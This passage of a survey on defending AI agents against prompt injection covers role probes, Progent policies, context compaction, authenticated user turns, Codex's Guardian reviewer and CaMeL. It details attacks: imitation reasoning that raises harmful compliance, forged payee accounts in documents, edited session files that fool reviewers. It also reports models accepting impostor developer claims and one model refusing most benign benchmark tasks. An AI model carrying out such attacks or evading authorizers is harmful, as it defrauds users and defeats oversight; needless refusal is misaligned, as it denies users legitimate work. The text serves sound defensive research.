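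Another of their experiments makes it less likely that this correlation arose because some wordings happened to be both more user-like and more persuasive. When the researchers added text imitating a model's own reasoning to requests for harmful content, the models complied 61% of the time. When a second model rephrased the imitation to keep its argument but remove the style of a model's reasoning, compliance fell to 10%. The quality of the argument mattered much less, since absurd justifications in that style worked about as well as plausible ones.

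Role labels leave a trace in a model's activations, since otherwise the probes could not have learned to recognize them. Ye and colleagues therefore go slightly too far when they conclude that the boundary between roles "does not exist in latent space", meaning in the model's internal representations. The trace is enough to identify the role of neutral text, but when the text has a strong style, the style outweighs it. The label is one clue to who is speaking, and an attacker controls most of the others. The researchers probed models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and the balance between these clues may differ in larger models.

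A model can also resist an injection by recognizing a familiar kind of attack, whoever seems to be speaking. Ye and colleagues think that current defences mostly work this way, and attackers who adapt their wording often get past them. Such defences also hinder users, because a model trained to distrust every request to upload a file will distrust the user's legitimate requests too.

Role probes might instead be used to flag tool output that the model represents as the user's words. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) tried a related method on a Qwen and a Gemma model, using the probability of the system role to tell attacks from harmless text. The scores ranged from 0.63 to 0.82 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The test was exploratory and used text in user messages instead of tool outputs, but scores in that range are too low to rely on a probe alone when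 deciding which actions may run.

### A test that the model set and marked

Users can also make false claims about who they are. Abbas and Xu (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, tested how five models respond when someone claims to have helped develop them. The models were ChatGPT and Claude (versions not given), Qwen3.7-Plus, Mistral Medium 3.5 and Llama 3.2. None accepted the claim on its own. Abbas and Xu then asked the models to write questions that would distinguish a real developer from an ordinary user, and to judge the answers.

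Claude refused, explaining that it had nothing to check the answers against. ChatGPT wrote questions but maintained that good answers would show knowledge, not identity. Qwen and Mistral wrote questions, some about supposedly non-public matters, and received detailed answers drawn from public documentation and general engineering knowledge. Both answered "Verified", and Qwen welcomed the impostor back and offered to help with the codebase. Llama also accepted the claim. All three had judged the answers to their own questions without an answer key.

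Abbas and Xu next asked Qwen and Mistral what the new status changed. Both answered that it changed nothing and brought no hidden mode, extra tool permissions or relaxed safety rules. Llama began to claim direct access to its own runtime settings and surroundings, though some of what it described did not match the computer it ran on. It still refused to provide server names, passwords or keys.

Abbas and Xu conclude that accepting a false identity and granting new privileges are separate failures. The distinction is sound, but the experiment gives it only modest support. The evidence that Qwen and Mistral granted no privileges comes mostly from the models' own statements, and the researchers connected no tools. The models could not have granted developer privileges even after accepting a false identity, because an ordinary chat window has none to grant.

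The agent in Ye and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, had a shell and a file of secrets. There was no further check between the model's reading of a web page and the upload, so a mistake about who was speaking led directly to an action. Whether a mistaken identity becomes real authority depends on the checks between the model's judgement and the tool. A harness could accidentally grant that authority if it saved a note that the user was a verified developer and later showed the note to an authorizer. Abbas and Xu did not observe this, but they warn against it and propose that only an external login system should be able to create or change a record of identity.

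Identity matters so much here because the instruction hierarchy, rather like an access control list, bases a speaker's authority over the model on who the speaker is. In a capability system, a program would gain no authority by sounding like the owner.

### Whether tokens can have privileges

Raghavan and Schneier (2025), in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, argue that prompt injection may be unsolvable in today's language models because "no mechanism exists to mark token privileges". They describe how attackers can get around the usual defenses. If developers mark off untrusted text with delimiters, attackers can include their own delimiters. If developers rank instructions, attackers can claim a high rank. Adding a second model to check the first gives attackers another model to deceive. Raghavan and Schneier argue that these models are useful because they follow instructions in ordinary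 language, and that injected instructions exploit the same ability.

Role labels assign every token to a role, but they do not limit what a token can do. A computer's processor can mark a region of memory as data and then block anything stored there from running as a program. A language model has no equivalent protection, so a stranger's email can affect the next tool call however the email is labeled.

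In *Chain-of-Authorization*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) take the opposite approach and train the model to check permissions as part of its reasoning. They attach permission labels to questions, documents and tools, and put the user's own labels in the system prompt. Before answering, the model must write out which labels the request requires, which the user holds, and whether they match. The model should go ahead only if the user holds every required label. The training examples include users with the right labels, users with the wrong ones, and members of the public with none.

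Li and colleagues trained three small models, Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. When the user had permission, the models chose and filled in phone actions correctly about 95% of the time, almost the same as after ordinary training on the task. They refused nearly every request when the user lacked permission. Performance fell more outside this task. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, Mistral scored 57%, compared with 67% after ordinary training.

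The refusals also held up under attack. The researchers tried eight ways of rewording forbidden questions about hazardous subjects, including appeals to authority and an automated search for wordings that worked. For users with the wrong labels, no attack succeeded more than 0.27% of the time on any of the three models. SudoLM, an earlier method, refused none of these requests on Qwen, even without an attack. The refusals were weakest on Qwen for users with no labels, where one attack succeeded 9% of the time and plain requests 6.5%.

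These results count against one of Raghavan and Schneier's broader claims, that existing methods of improving models won't help protect against attacks. They do not address the objection about tokens, because every attack came through the user's request, and the permission labels were correct and could not be changed by the attacker. Li and colleagues did not test forged labels or instructions planted in a document or tool output, which are the cases that concern Raghavan and Schneier.

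One of Li and colleagues' experiments shows why those cases matter. They took requests that Qwen normally answered and inserted a contradictory judgement at one stage of the process, such as a statement in the reasoning that the permissions did not match. The refusal rate rose from 0% to 100%. They take this as evidence that the written reasoning determines the outcome. If so, anyone who can alter that reasoning can alter the decision. They reported only changes from permission to refusal, whereas an attacker would want the reverse. Ye and colleagues found that models treat imitation reasoning as their own, so the most important test still to run is whether inserted reasoning can turn a refusal into permission.

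Even a perfect version of the method would not solve the confused deputy problem, because it does not check where a command came from. If a stranger's email leads the office manager's agent to call the shell, the manager holds the label that the shell requires, so *R* ⊆ *U* and the check passes.

For tools and documents, a few lines of ordinary code in the harness could make the same comparison, and no wording could change the result. Training has a clearer advantage for knowledge stored in the model itself, such as what it learned about chemistry. A harness cannot withhold that knowledge the way it can withhold a document, so some model has to recognize which questions call on it.

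OpenAI does not rely on training alone for its agents either. It describes designing them to resist prompt injection by looking for combinations of a "source", through which an attacker can influence the system, and a "sink", an action that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party. This analysis requires the software around the model, the harness, to track where text came from, but it does not require the model to identify the speaker correctly. In August 2026, He and colleagues found that harnesses can also make mistakes, relabeling text from a tool as an instruction from the user or the system.

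## A summary read as the user's request

Harnesses also relabel text in normal use. When a session outgrows the model's context window, the harness has a model summarize the conversation so far, and many harnesses then present that summary as a message from the user. The agent continues its task, and the user may not notice. But some authorizers decide what an agent may do by reading the latest user message, which is now the model-written summary. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) tested what such authorizers then allow.

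### A policy written from the request

A fixed list of approved payees, like the one in ScopeGate, has to serve every task the user might set. A *request-derived authorizer* instead derives a separate policy from each request. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system. In its main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the actions listed in an email from Alice. A language model reads this request and the tool descriptions, then writes a policy, a set of rules about tool names and arguments. This initial policy allows only a search for Alice's email. As with ScopeGate, ordinary code then checks every tool call and blocks any that no rule allows.

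In her email, Alice asks for a summary of the user's recent mail, posted to the user's Slack account. The agent now needs more tools, so the model proposes a wider policy. An SMT solver, a program that settles logical questions mechanically, checks whether the new policy allows any call that the old one did not. If A(P) is the set of calls that a policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when A(P′) ⊆ A(P). Any other update needs approval from a person or from a setting that the user chose beforehand. One of the recent emails might contain an injected instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if the instruction misleads the model that writes the policy, the solver will classify the new permission as an expansion, and the approver can refuse it. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticizes Progent's updates for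 relying on prompt engineering, a criticism that the solver answers only if the approver is careful.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant text to misdirect an agent doing banking, Slack, travel and office tasks. With gpt-4o, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. The test automatically approved every policy expansion to imitate a careless user, so the reduction came from the policies rather than from careful review by a user.

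These results depend on Shi and colleagues' stated assumption that attackers may control anything the tools return, but the user's request is always benign. Progent identifies that request by its position in the conversation. Fei and colleagues use the term *request slot* for the position where the latest user message should appear. The authorizer treats any text in that slot as evidence of permission, whoever wrote it.

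Fei and colleagues made one change to Progent before testing it. Progent's own integrations write the policy once per session, but Fei and colleagues had it write a new policy for each request so that the agent could take on later tasks. Most of their findings about Progent concern this variant.

### Where the summary goes

*Context compaction* is the replacement of earlier conversation with a shorter version so that a session can continue within the model's context limit. In coding agents, the harness usually has a model write a summary and resumes from that. SyFI TraceLab's *How many context compactions does a coding session undergo?* found at least one compaction in 8.8% of 8,058 sessions. The rate was 17.4% for Codex sessions and 4.4% for Claude sessions. Sessions with any compaction averaged 3.5, and 79% of compactions followed a tool result, in the middle of a task. These figures are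 estimates because the analysis infers compactions from sudden drops in context length.

Fei and colleagues recorded 1,108 automatic compactions, 100 in Claude Code and 1,008 in Codex. The harness inserted the summary as a user message every time. Codex also keeps some of the user's own messages but puts the summary after them, so in both products the summary appears where the user's request would go. For the Codex sessions, the researchers set the token limit to 15,000 to make compaction frequent. These sessions all compacted on the user's own computer and did not use the server-side compaction that OpenAI's *Compaction* guide also describes.

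The large count adds little, because a harness that follows the same code will put the summary in the same place each time. The code of eight other harnesses, including Gemini CLI, OpenHands and Cline, also puts it there, which is more informative. Harnesses can do otherwise, as OpenClaw does by keeping summaries quoted as prior context, separate from the current request.

Fei and colleagues illustrate the danger with a banking agent. A user asks how much they spent in March. One of the transactions the agent reads contains an injected instruction to pay an attacker, and the agent tries to make the payment. Progent blocks it because the policy for a question about spending allows no transfers. Then the session compacts, and the summary lists the blocked transfer as unfinished work. Compaction does not trigger a new policy, but the next request does. The policy generator reads the summary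 in the request slot and writes a policy that allows exactly one transfer, to the attacker's account.

As at Tymshare, every component worked as intended. The compactor preserved details a later session might need, the generator turned text it processed as a request into permissions, and the code enforced them. The mistake was that the harness labeled the compactor's summary as the user's request. In the logic of access control, "the compactor says that the user asked for this" is a different statement from "the user asked for this", and only the second should count as the user's permission.

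This can happen without an attacker. Fei and colleagues cite an August 2026 report from a Codex user in which a summary described the assistant's own plan as something the user had authorized.

### The same summary in two positions

Fei and colleagues placed identical summaries in two positions to separate the effect of the label from the effect of the text. They used banking tasks from AgentDojo, with gpt-4o-mini as both agent and compactor and gpt-4o as the policy generator. After each compaction, the user asked the agent in the next message to continue where it had left off.

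When the summary was in the request slot, the new policy was wider than the old one in 21 of 30 runs, and in 16 it contained the attacker's account number. When the same summary was presented as a tool result, neither happened in any of 28 runs. Progent's design guarantees this second result, because the generator does not read tool results when it writes a policy for a new request. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about how models weigh the two labels, but it does establish that the wider permissions came from the text in the slot and not from the request to continue.

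In the first of two further controls, the user restated the original request in place of the summary, and the policy widened in 5 of 30 runs but never included the attacker's account. In the second, the researchers cut the injected passage out of the summary, and the policy still widened in 9 of 16 runs, again without the attacker's account. A summary in the slot therefore tends to loosen the policy even when it contains nothing hostile, and injected text can make the extra permission cover the attacker's account.

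In a larger comparison, attacks succeeded after compaction in 31 of 100 cases with Progent running and 33 of 100 with no authorizer. A repeat of the Progent runs gave 26. Progent's protection before compaction had largely disappeared.

Whether a policy contained the attacker's identifier, usually an account number or an email address, depended heavily on how the compactor wrote the summary. Fei and colleagues examined 1,472 summaries, written with their own prompts and with prompts from real products. The compactor left the identifier out of 918 of them. None of the resulting policies contained it, as one would expect, because the generator would have had to guess it. When the summary kept the identifier, a warning helped. Under the products' own prompts, policies included the identifier in only 7 of 230 cases in which the summary called it suspicious, malicious or something similar, compared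 with 349 of 536 cases without such a word. Adding a single warning sentence to otherwise unchanged summaries lowered the rate from 61% to 39%, so the warning itself has an effect.

Leaving the attacker's account number out of the summary does not make the policy safe, however. Of 410 banking policies written from summaries without that number, 78 would still have allowed the attacker's transfer because they did not restrict the recipient. When the researchers ran agents under open policies like these, the agents reread the poisoned item, found the account there and made the payment or other harmful call in 26 of 80 runs.

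### An account the user had already given

Newer models write safer summaries of the usual attacks. With gpt-5.4-mini and gpt-5.5 as compactors, the summaries flagged the injected instruction in 219 of the 220 cases where they kept the attacker's identifier. Claude Code's default model kept the attacker's account in 19 of 20 live sessions, but recorded it as part of an instruction that the agent had declined, and the policies left the account out.

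The attacker can avoid these warnings by not giving an instruction. A false account number in a landlord's notice looks like an ordinary fact about where to send the rent. Fei and colleagues tested this in a case that should have been easy for the authorizer, because the user had already stated the correct account.

In each session, the user first gave the landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. The attacker had written the notice, which stated a different account number as plain data. The session was then compacted, and the user asked the agent to pay this month's rent. The compactors were gpt-5.4-mini and gpt-5.5, each used with both the Claude Code and Codex compaction prompts.

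In 290 of 320 cases, the policy that gpt-4o wrote from the summary allowed payment to the account in the notice. With gpt-5.5, a stronger generator, these failures fell to 189 of 320. Neither model's policies allowed the payment when written from the user's messages alone. When the notice contained an injected instruction instead of plain data, no policy that either model wrote for the rent payment allowed the attacker's account.

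A permission to pay the wrong account does harm only if the agent uses it. When the researchers ran gpt-5.4-mini as the agent, it completed the transfer to the notice's account in 33 of 80 sessions. The agent therefore made the same mistake fairly often as the authorizer that was supposed to restrain it.

Claude Code and Codex do not use Progent, so these results do not show an attack on either product as its users run it. Fei and colleagues took summaries written by the products, or with the products' prompts, and gave them to Progent separately. In the test closest to real use, Claude Code compacted live sessions after reading a notice with a bare account field, and the policies written from its summaries allowed a redirected rent payment in 4 of 5 sessions. Five sessions are too few for a reliable rate, but they show that a current product's summary can include the false account without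 a warning.

### What text alone cannot establish

Even a better compactor may not learn to flag false accounts as reliably as it flags injected instructions. Fei and colleagues prove a limit that applies to any *text-only* authorizer, meaning one whose input has nothing besides the text itself to identify who wrote which part.

Suppose the authorizer must decide whether to allow a payment to the account in a notice. Let t be everything that the compactor and policy generator read, and id(t) the account number in the notice. Let P_L be the probability distribution of t when the real landlord wrote the notice, and P_A its distribution when the attacker did. Let g(t) be the probability that the resulting policy allows payment to id(t). g(t) depends only on t, because the authorizer has no other information.

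The probability of allowing payment to a genuine notice's account, p_L, is the average of g(t) under P_L. The probability of allowing payment to a forged notice's account, p_A, is the average under P_A. If the possible texts form a countable set, the difference is

p_L − p_A = Σ g(t) × [P_L(t) − P_A(t)],

with the sum running over all possible texts. Since g(t) must lie between 0 and 1, the sum is largest when g(t) is 1 for every text that the landlord is more likely to produce than the attacker, and 0 for every other text. The value it then reaches is the *total variation distance* between the two distributions, written TV(P_L, P_A). This distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when no text could come from both writers. Therefore

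p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A).

The bound is tight because an authorizer that used exactly that rule would reach it. But to build one, a developer would have to know both distributions, including how the attacker writes.

If the distance is 0.2, an authorizer that admits 95% of genuine accounts must admit at least 75% of forged ones, and may well admit more. Suppose the only clue is a reference number, which appears in 90% of genuine notices and 70% of forged ones, so that the distance is 0.2. An authorizer that admits only notices with a number falls short of 95% of the genuine ones. To reach 95%, it must also admit half of the notices without a number, and it then admits 85% of the forged ones.

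An attacker can make a forged notice indistinguishable from a genuine one by copying the landlord's format exactly and choosing an account number that looks like any other. The authorizer must then treat the two alike, however capable its models are. Injected instructions are easier for a good model to catch because landlords do not normally address commands to an AI agent, so such text differs greatly from a genuine notice.

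The bound does not explain the 290 failures in the rent test. It limits how well an authorizer can tell genuine notices from forged ones, but an authorizer can also refuse both, which makes p_L and p_A zero. Refusing both was right in the rent test, because the user had already named the payee and had not asked to change it. The policies written from the user's own words resulted in refusal every time. After compaction, the authorizer no longer had a reliable way to tell the user's statement from the notice's. A harness can preserve that distinction without detecting forgeries.

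### Simpler repairs

The easiest change is to stop putting the summary in the request slot. If the harness presents it as a tool result, the policy generator reads only the user's new message. In the rent test, that message was "pay this month's rent", which doesn't include an account number. Policies written from it alone left the recipient open in every session, so the agent could have paid anyone. The user had given the right account earlier, but with this change the policy generator doesn't receive it.

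Telling the compactor to leave out account numbers fails for a similar reason. Such a prompt removed the attacker's account from every summary, but the policies still allowed the attacker's transfer in 41% of banking runs.

Another option is to keep Progent's original arrangement and freeze the policy at the first request, so that no later summary can influence it. The agent then often lacks the permissions for whatever the user asks next. Fei and colleagues measured this in 60 two-task sessions with no attacks and no compaction. The agent completed the second task in 7 sessions with a frozen policy and in 41 with a new policy for each request.

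For an agent that does one job per session, those numbers hardly matter, and a frozen policy may be the better choice. For a general assistant, a loss of that size would probably lead users to turn the authorizer off. Another option is to keep the first policy and ask the user to approve each expansion, as Shi and colleagues recommend for sensitive work. A user who saw an unfamiliar payee might object. Shi and colleagues found that only 6% of policy updates in their AgentDojo tests were expansions, which suggests that users would see few requests within one task, but a session with many different tasks would produce more. Anthropic gives "approval fatigue" as a reason for building its automatic reviewer, since people who click "approve" often enough stop paying attention to the requests.

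Freezing the first policy also does not stop Progent's updates during a task. In the rent sessions, even before any compaction, an update based on tool results added permission to pay the account in the notice in 8 of 80 cases. The researchers ran these updates without confirmation, as Progent's own scripts do.

### Authenticating the user's turns

Fei and colleagues fix this by giving the agent and the authorizer different inputs. The agent still reads the summary, because it needs a record of what it has done so far. The authorizer receives only the user's messages, complete and unchanged. The researchers call the component that enforces this a *witnessed-request gate*.

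When a user message arrives, the harness gives it the next number in the session and computes a *message authentication code*, a short tag that nobody can produce without a secret key. The tag covers the message's exact text, its number, its source and the session's identifier, so any later change to these makes the tag invalid. Developers can also have the harness tag the output of tools they trust, but the harness never tags the compactor's text.

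When the session compacts, a trusted part of the harness copies all the tagged messages word for word. It then computes another tag over the ordered list, the number of messages and the compaction number, which commits the harness to one particular sequence.

Before the policy generator runs, the gate checks the tag on each message and the tag on the list. It also checks that the messages are numbered consecutively from 1 and that their total matches a count the harness keeps separately. It rejects any list from a compaction it has already processed. If every check passes, the gate sends the messages to the policy generator. If any check fails, the authorizer installs an empty policy, under which the agent can make no tool calls.

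Each check stops a different attack. Suppose a user writes "Pay the rent" and later "Cancel that payment", and the attacker can alter the session's saved file through the agent. Without the individual tags, the attacker could insert an invented message. Without the commitment to an order, the attacker could replace the cancellation with a second copy of "Pay the rent", whose tag is genuine. Without the count, the attacker could remove the cancellation from the end of the list, and the remaining messages would still be authentic and in sequence.

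Fei and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the policy generator receives either exactly the user's messages or nothing, except with negligible probability. An attacker can therefore prevent the agent from acting but cannot add to what the generator reads. They then reran 40 attacked AgentDojo sessions, varying what the authorizer and the agent read after compaction:

| Authorizer reads | Agent reads | Policies containing the attacker's identifier | Attacker's actions completed | User's tasks completed |
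|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Summary as user message | 18 | 7 | 9 |
| New message only | Summary as tool result | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| User's messages, through the gate | Summary as user message | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| User's messages, through the gate | Summary as tool result | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| User's messages, through the gate | User's messages only | 0 | 1 | 26 |
| Original request, no compaction | Full conversation | 1 | 2 | 27 |

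The single attack that succeeded through the gate had also succeeded without compaction, so the summary did not cause it. No successes in 40 sessions is encouraging but statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%.

On these tasks, the gate did barely better than moving the summary to a tool result, which also stopped every attack and allowed 18 completed tasks, compared with 19 for the gate. The rent test is better evidence for the gate, because the user's earlier message contained the one fact that the policy needed, and the gate preserved it. With the gate in place, gpt-5.4-mini tried 34 times to pay the account given in the notice, and the authorizer blocked every attempt.

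The gate adds little overhead. Checking the tags took 0.25 to 0.40 milliseconds per request, and each message needs a 32-byte tag. Fei and colleagues have tested it on replayed benchmark sessions but have not yet built it into a production harness.

Its assumptions are more demanding. The keys and counters must be out of the agent's reach, which is hard to ensure when the agent can run commands on the same computer. The harness must also correctly identify which messages come from the user. In Claude Code, an agent can delegate work to a sub-agent. The parent agent writes the sub-agent's first "user" message, and a careless design would tag that message as the user's. The gate would also authenticate anything the user pastes, including any hidden instructions in it.

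The tags also differ from capabilities in that a tag establishes only who said something, and a language model still has to work out what the speaker meant to permit. When the agent read the summary, 5 or 6 of the 40 policies written through the gate would have allowed the attacker's action, because the user's request had not specified the recipient.

### The change to Codex

Other authorizers check each action instead of writing a policy in advance, and a misplaced summary can cause them to make mistakes too. AlignmentCheck, part of the open-source security system LlamaFirewall, compares an agent's latest action with the user message that opens the conversation. Before compaction, it flagged the attacker's transfer in 38 of 40 banking cases. When a summary was the opening message, it allowed the transfer in 42 of 180 cases where the summary included the attacker's account and in 8 of 162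 cases where it did not.

Codex has a reviewer of this type, named Guardian in its code, which can approve or deny the main agent's requests to act outside its sandbox in place of the user. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, Guardian is a separate agent that reads a condensed transcript containing user messages, the main agent's updates, and relevant tool calls and results. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that it approved about 99% of such requests inside OpenAI and caught 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections aimed at running remote code, exposing secrets or uploading data. They also found ways to mislead it, and do not expect reviewers of this kind ever to provide firm guarantees.

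On August 31, 2026, OpenAI changed Codex to preserve the evidence held by its reviewer, Guardian, when a session compacts. *Codex CLI v0.153.0-alpha.5 & alpha.6* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how OpenAI extended this two days later to restarts and to cases where the user rolls the session back. Rolling back past a compaction now deletes the evidence stored with that compaction, so that old approvals do not persist. On October 15, OpenAI relabeled compaction summaries in Guardian's transcript as coming from the assistant instead of the user.

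Fei and colleagues compared a Codex version from before the October change with one from after it. They stopped live sessions after the first compaction and added the attacker's payment as the next proposed action. With Codex's original summaries, each version approved 2 of 33 payments where the user had told the agent to follow a landlord's notice and none of 18 otherwise. The researchers then edited the summary in the saved session file to present the attacker's payment as a pending request from the user. The older version approved 5 of 33 payments and the newer one none. These numbers are small, and an attacker would need to be able to edit the session file, but the result fits the purpose of the change.

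OpenAI's change and the gate both count only the user's messages as the user's authorization, but they identify those messages differently. Codex relies on labels that the harness stores with each message. Fei and colleagues wrote a similar filter, which passes on every user message except those marked as summaries. When the conversation stayed inside one running program, the filter and the gate gave the policy generator identical text in all 40 sessions. When the messages passed through a file that the agent could edit, the filter accepted copied user messages and messages spliced in from elsewhere. The gate rejected these and every other attempt in 608 trials of eight kinds of attack.

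The simpler method is enough for a harness that keeps the user's messages where the agent cannot write, as Fei and colleagues say. The cryptography is worth adding when a session continues from a saved file or draws on stored memory that the agent can change.

Neither method helps when the user leaves the choice of payee to a document. If the user writes "pay the rent to the account in the landlord's notice", the authenticated message contains no account number. The authorizer can refuse the payment, ask the user, or accept the number in the notice, and the text-only bound again limits how well it can recognize a forgery. To do better than that bound, it needs information about where the notice came from. CaMeL attaches such information to individual values instead of reading permission from the request slot. After compaction, it let the attacker's action through in 3 of 36 banking sessions.

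## Tool outputs that carry their source with them

When a tool fetches a landlord's notice from the user's inbox, the harness can identify the tool and often the sender. Most agents then place the text in the context window, and when the model later writes a payment call, nothing in the call records that the account number came from the notice. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind that keeps this record. The name is short for "CApabilities for MachinE Learning", although its capabilities differ from the references Hardy wanted for the compiler.

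### A planner that never reads the data

CaMeL builds on the "dual LLM" pattern, which the software developer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains both designs. In the dual LLM pattern, a privileged model receives the user's request and chooses the actions but never reads outside text. A quarantined model reads outside text but has no tools. If the quarantined model summarizes an email, the software stores the summary under a name such as `$email-summary-1`. The privileged model never reads the summary but can use that name to have the software display it.

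In CaMeL, the privileged model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, then writes a program in a restricted form of Python that makes the tool calls the task needs. It writes the program before any tool runs, so text from a tool cannot influence the code. When the program needs a fact from outside text, such as an address, it calls the quarantined model like a function and specifies the type of answer.

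An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program step by step and records where each value came from and who may read it. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), an extension of CaMeL, calls these records Sources and Readers. A value computed from other values inherits their records. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs that tool's policy, a Python function that allows or denies the call based on the arguments and their records.

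CaMeL thus recreates, outside the model, the separation of code and data that protects databases against SQL injection. It derives the program only from the user's request and treats tool outputs only as data.

### Sending Bob the document

In the example that Debenedetti and colleagues use, a user asks the agent to send Bob a document that he requested at their last meeting. The user adds that the meeting notes contain both Bob's address and the name of the document. A simplified program for this task could look like this:

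```
notes   = find_meeting_notes()
address = ask_quarantined("Find Bob's email address", notes, Email)
title   = ask_quarantined("Find the document Bob wants", notes, Text)
doc     = fetch_document(title)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=doc)
```

The interpreter runs the first line and stores the notes. In this example, several people can edit them, so the interpreter labels them untrusted. On the next two lines, the quarantined model reads the notes and returns an address and a title, which inherit that label. The fourth line fetches the document, whose permitted readers are the people with access to it. On the last line, the interpreter checks the private document and the address from an untrusted source against the policy for sending email.

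Suppose an attacker adds a line to the notes telling the agent to forward the user's inbox to a stranger. The quarantined model may try to follow the instruction, but it has no tool for forwarding anything and can return only an address or a title. The program's five steps are already fixed, and nothing in the notes can add a sixth or replace the email tool with the shell.

The attacker can still supply a false address. The quarantined model may return it because it follows an instruction in the notes, or because the notes now give it as Bob's address. The program then runs exactly as the planner wrote it, and the document goes to the attacker. The attacker could also change the title so that the program fetches a different document. Debenedetti and colleagues identified this weakness in the dual LLM pattern, and CaMeL adds labels and policies to address it.

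Whether either change works depends on the policy. In Willison's version of a similar task, the agent may send the email without asking only if the recipient is trusted. An address from the notes is trusted only if the user's policy already lists it; otherwise, the user has to approve the message. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes another possible policy, which blocks an email if it contains private data that the recipient has no right to read. If Bob already has access to the document, his real address passes this check and the attacker's fails. The check also stops the program from sending Bob a different document that he isn't allowed to read.

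But people often ask for a document because they don't have access to it. In that case neither Bob nor the attacker is a permitted reader, both addresses have the same label, and the system has to block the email or ask the user. The labels can't establish that the address is Bob's, but they still let the system recognize when it needs to ask and show where the address came from.

### Labels are not keys

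In *Capabilities and prompt injection*, a mailing-list discussion that Karp (2025) started, Mark Miller commented that CaMeL's capabilities "don't even sound vaguely like ocaps" (object capabilities). Miller, who co-wrote *Capability Myths Demolished*, compared them to *taint tracking*, in which software marks data from an untrusted source and passes the mark on to anything computed from that data. Taint tracking is one form of *information flow control*, which uses labels on data to restrict where the data may go.

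A CaMeL label doesn't give its holder access to anything, unlike the references Hardy wanted, which give access to a file. The interpreter can call every connected tool, and those tools act with the user's logins. The interpreter's authority is therefore still ambient, and the policies limit how the program may use it. If a policy is too loose, the program can use a tool's full power with any value passed to that tool.

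Labels could nevertheless have saved Tymshare's billing records. The name (SYSX)BILL would have been labeled as coming from the user, and (SYSX)STAT as coming from the operators. A policy could then have required each file to be opened with only the rights of whoever supplied its name. Someone would have had to write that policy, whereas a capability would have required no rule. But labels, unlike capabilities, follow data after a program has read it. An agent with a capability to email anyone still has to choose a recipient, and a label shows whether the address came from the user or from a file that others can edit.

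Miller thought taint tracking could be very valuable but doubted that it provides the hard guarantees Debenedetti and colleagues claim. It works well if the planner only makes mistakes, but such a planner could in principle write anything that a malicious one could. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found gaps of this kind in CaMeL's interpreter. For instance, inserting an untrusted value into a longer text implicitly made the value trusted.

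Labels can also miss information revealed by code that does not run. Suppose a program sets two variables, `tmp` and `rich`, to true. If the user's secret bank balance is above a threshold, it sets `tmp` to false. If `tmp` is still true, it then sets `rich` to false. For a high balance, the program skips that last step, so `rich` stays true and the interpreter never labels it secret. The program can then send an email if `rich` is true, and the recipient learns that the balance is high.

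An attacker would have to get the planner to write such code, and the planner does not read the attacker's text, so a false address is the more practical threat. The one indirect route is through error messages. When a program fails, CaMeL sends the planner an error message and lets it try again, in a loop that the interpreter does not track. CaMeL censors those messages, but Garby and colleagues point out that this provides no formal guarantee. Stricter tracking can close such gaps and comes with proofs, though Miller warns that it also rejects much correct code.

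### What AgentDojo measures

Much of the evidence about CaMeL comes from AgentDojo, the benchmark on which Shi and colleagues tested Progent. It has 97 user tasks and 35 attacker goals, such as making a payment to the attacker, across four simulated settings. Evaluators pair each task with every attacker goal in the same setting and place the attack in data that the agent may read. One function then checks whether the agent completed the user's task, and another checks whether it achieved the attacker's goal. The first check is needed because an agent that did nothing would resist every attack.

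Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo for groups of agents. They divided the tools in each setting among two to four sub-agents and added an orchestrator agent that receives the user's request and delegates parts of it. They ran CaMeL without policies on every agent, so their results measure the effect of the fixed program alone. Across five models, with 949 attacked tasks for each, the average attack success rate fell from 12.9% without CaMeL to 0.2% with it. GPT-4.1 had the largest drop, from 36.1% to 0.5%.

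Results from two of the newer models show that AgentDojo is becoming less informative. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this may reflect the benchmark's attacks rather than general immunity. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 tasks even with no attack, possibly because it associated the benchmark with prompt injection.

Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the banking tasks with and without its policies. When there were no attacks, CaMeL with GPT-5.2 completed 32 of 48 runs without policies and 18 with them. With MiMo-v2.5, it completed 34 without policies and 18 with them. Under attack, the attacker succeeded in 5 of the 622 runs that finished without policies and in none of those that finished with them.

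On these figures, the policies halved the number of completed tasks to stop attacks that succeeded less than 1% of the time without them. But the fixed program is unusually effective against AgentDojo's attacks. In 97 of the 144 banking pairs, the attack needs a step that would never appear in a program for the user's task. The standard attacks also give the agent instructions, whereas the landlord's notice in Fei and colleagues' rent test stated a false account number. Policies on recipients matter most against false facts like this, which are rare in AgentDojo.

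Two of the five successful attacks came from a task in which the user told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner wrote a program that could call each tool if the file instructed it to. The program was fixed, as CaMeL requires, but whoever wrote the file could still choose the tool calls.

According to Garby and colleagues, two attacks succeeded in Debenedetti and colleagues' own evaluation of CaMeL. In one, the agent made a payment that a document told it to make, which they consider outside the threats CaMeL should stop. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and AgentDojo counted the attacker's text in the quotation as a successful attack.

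### When one agent instructs another

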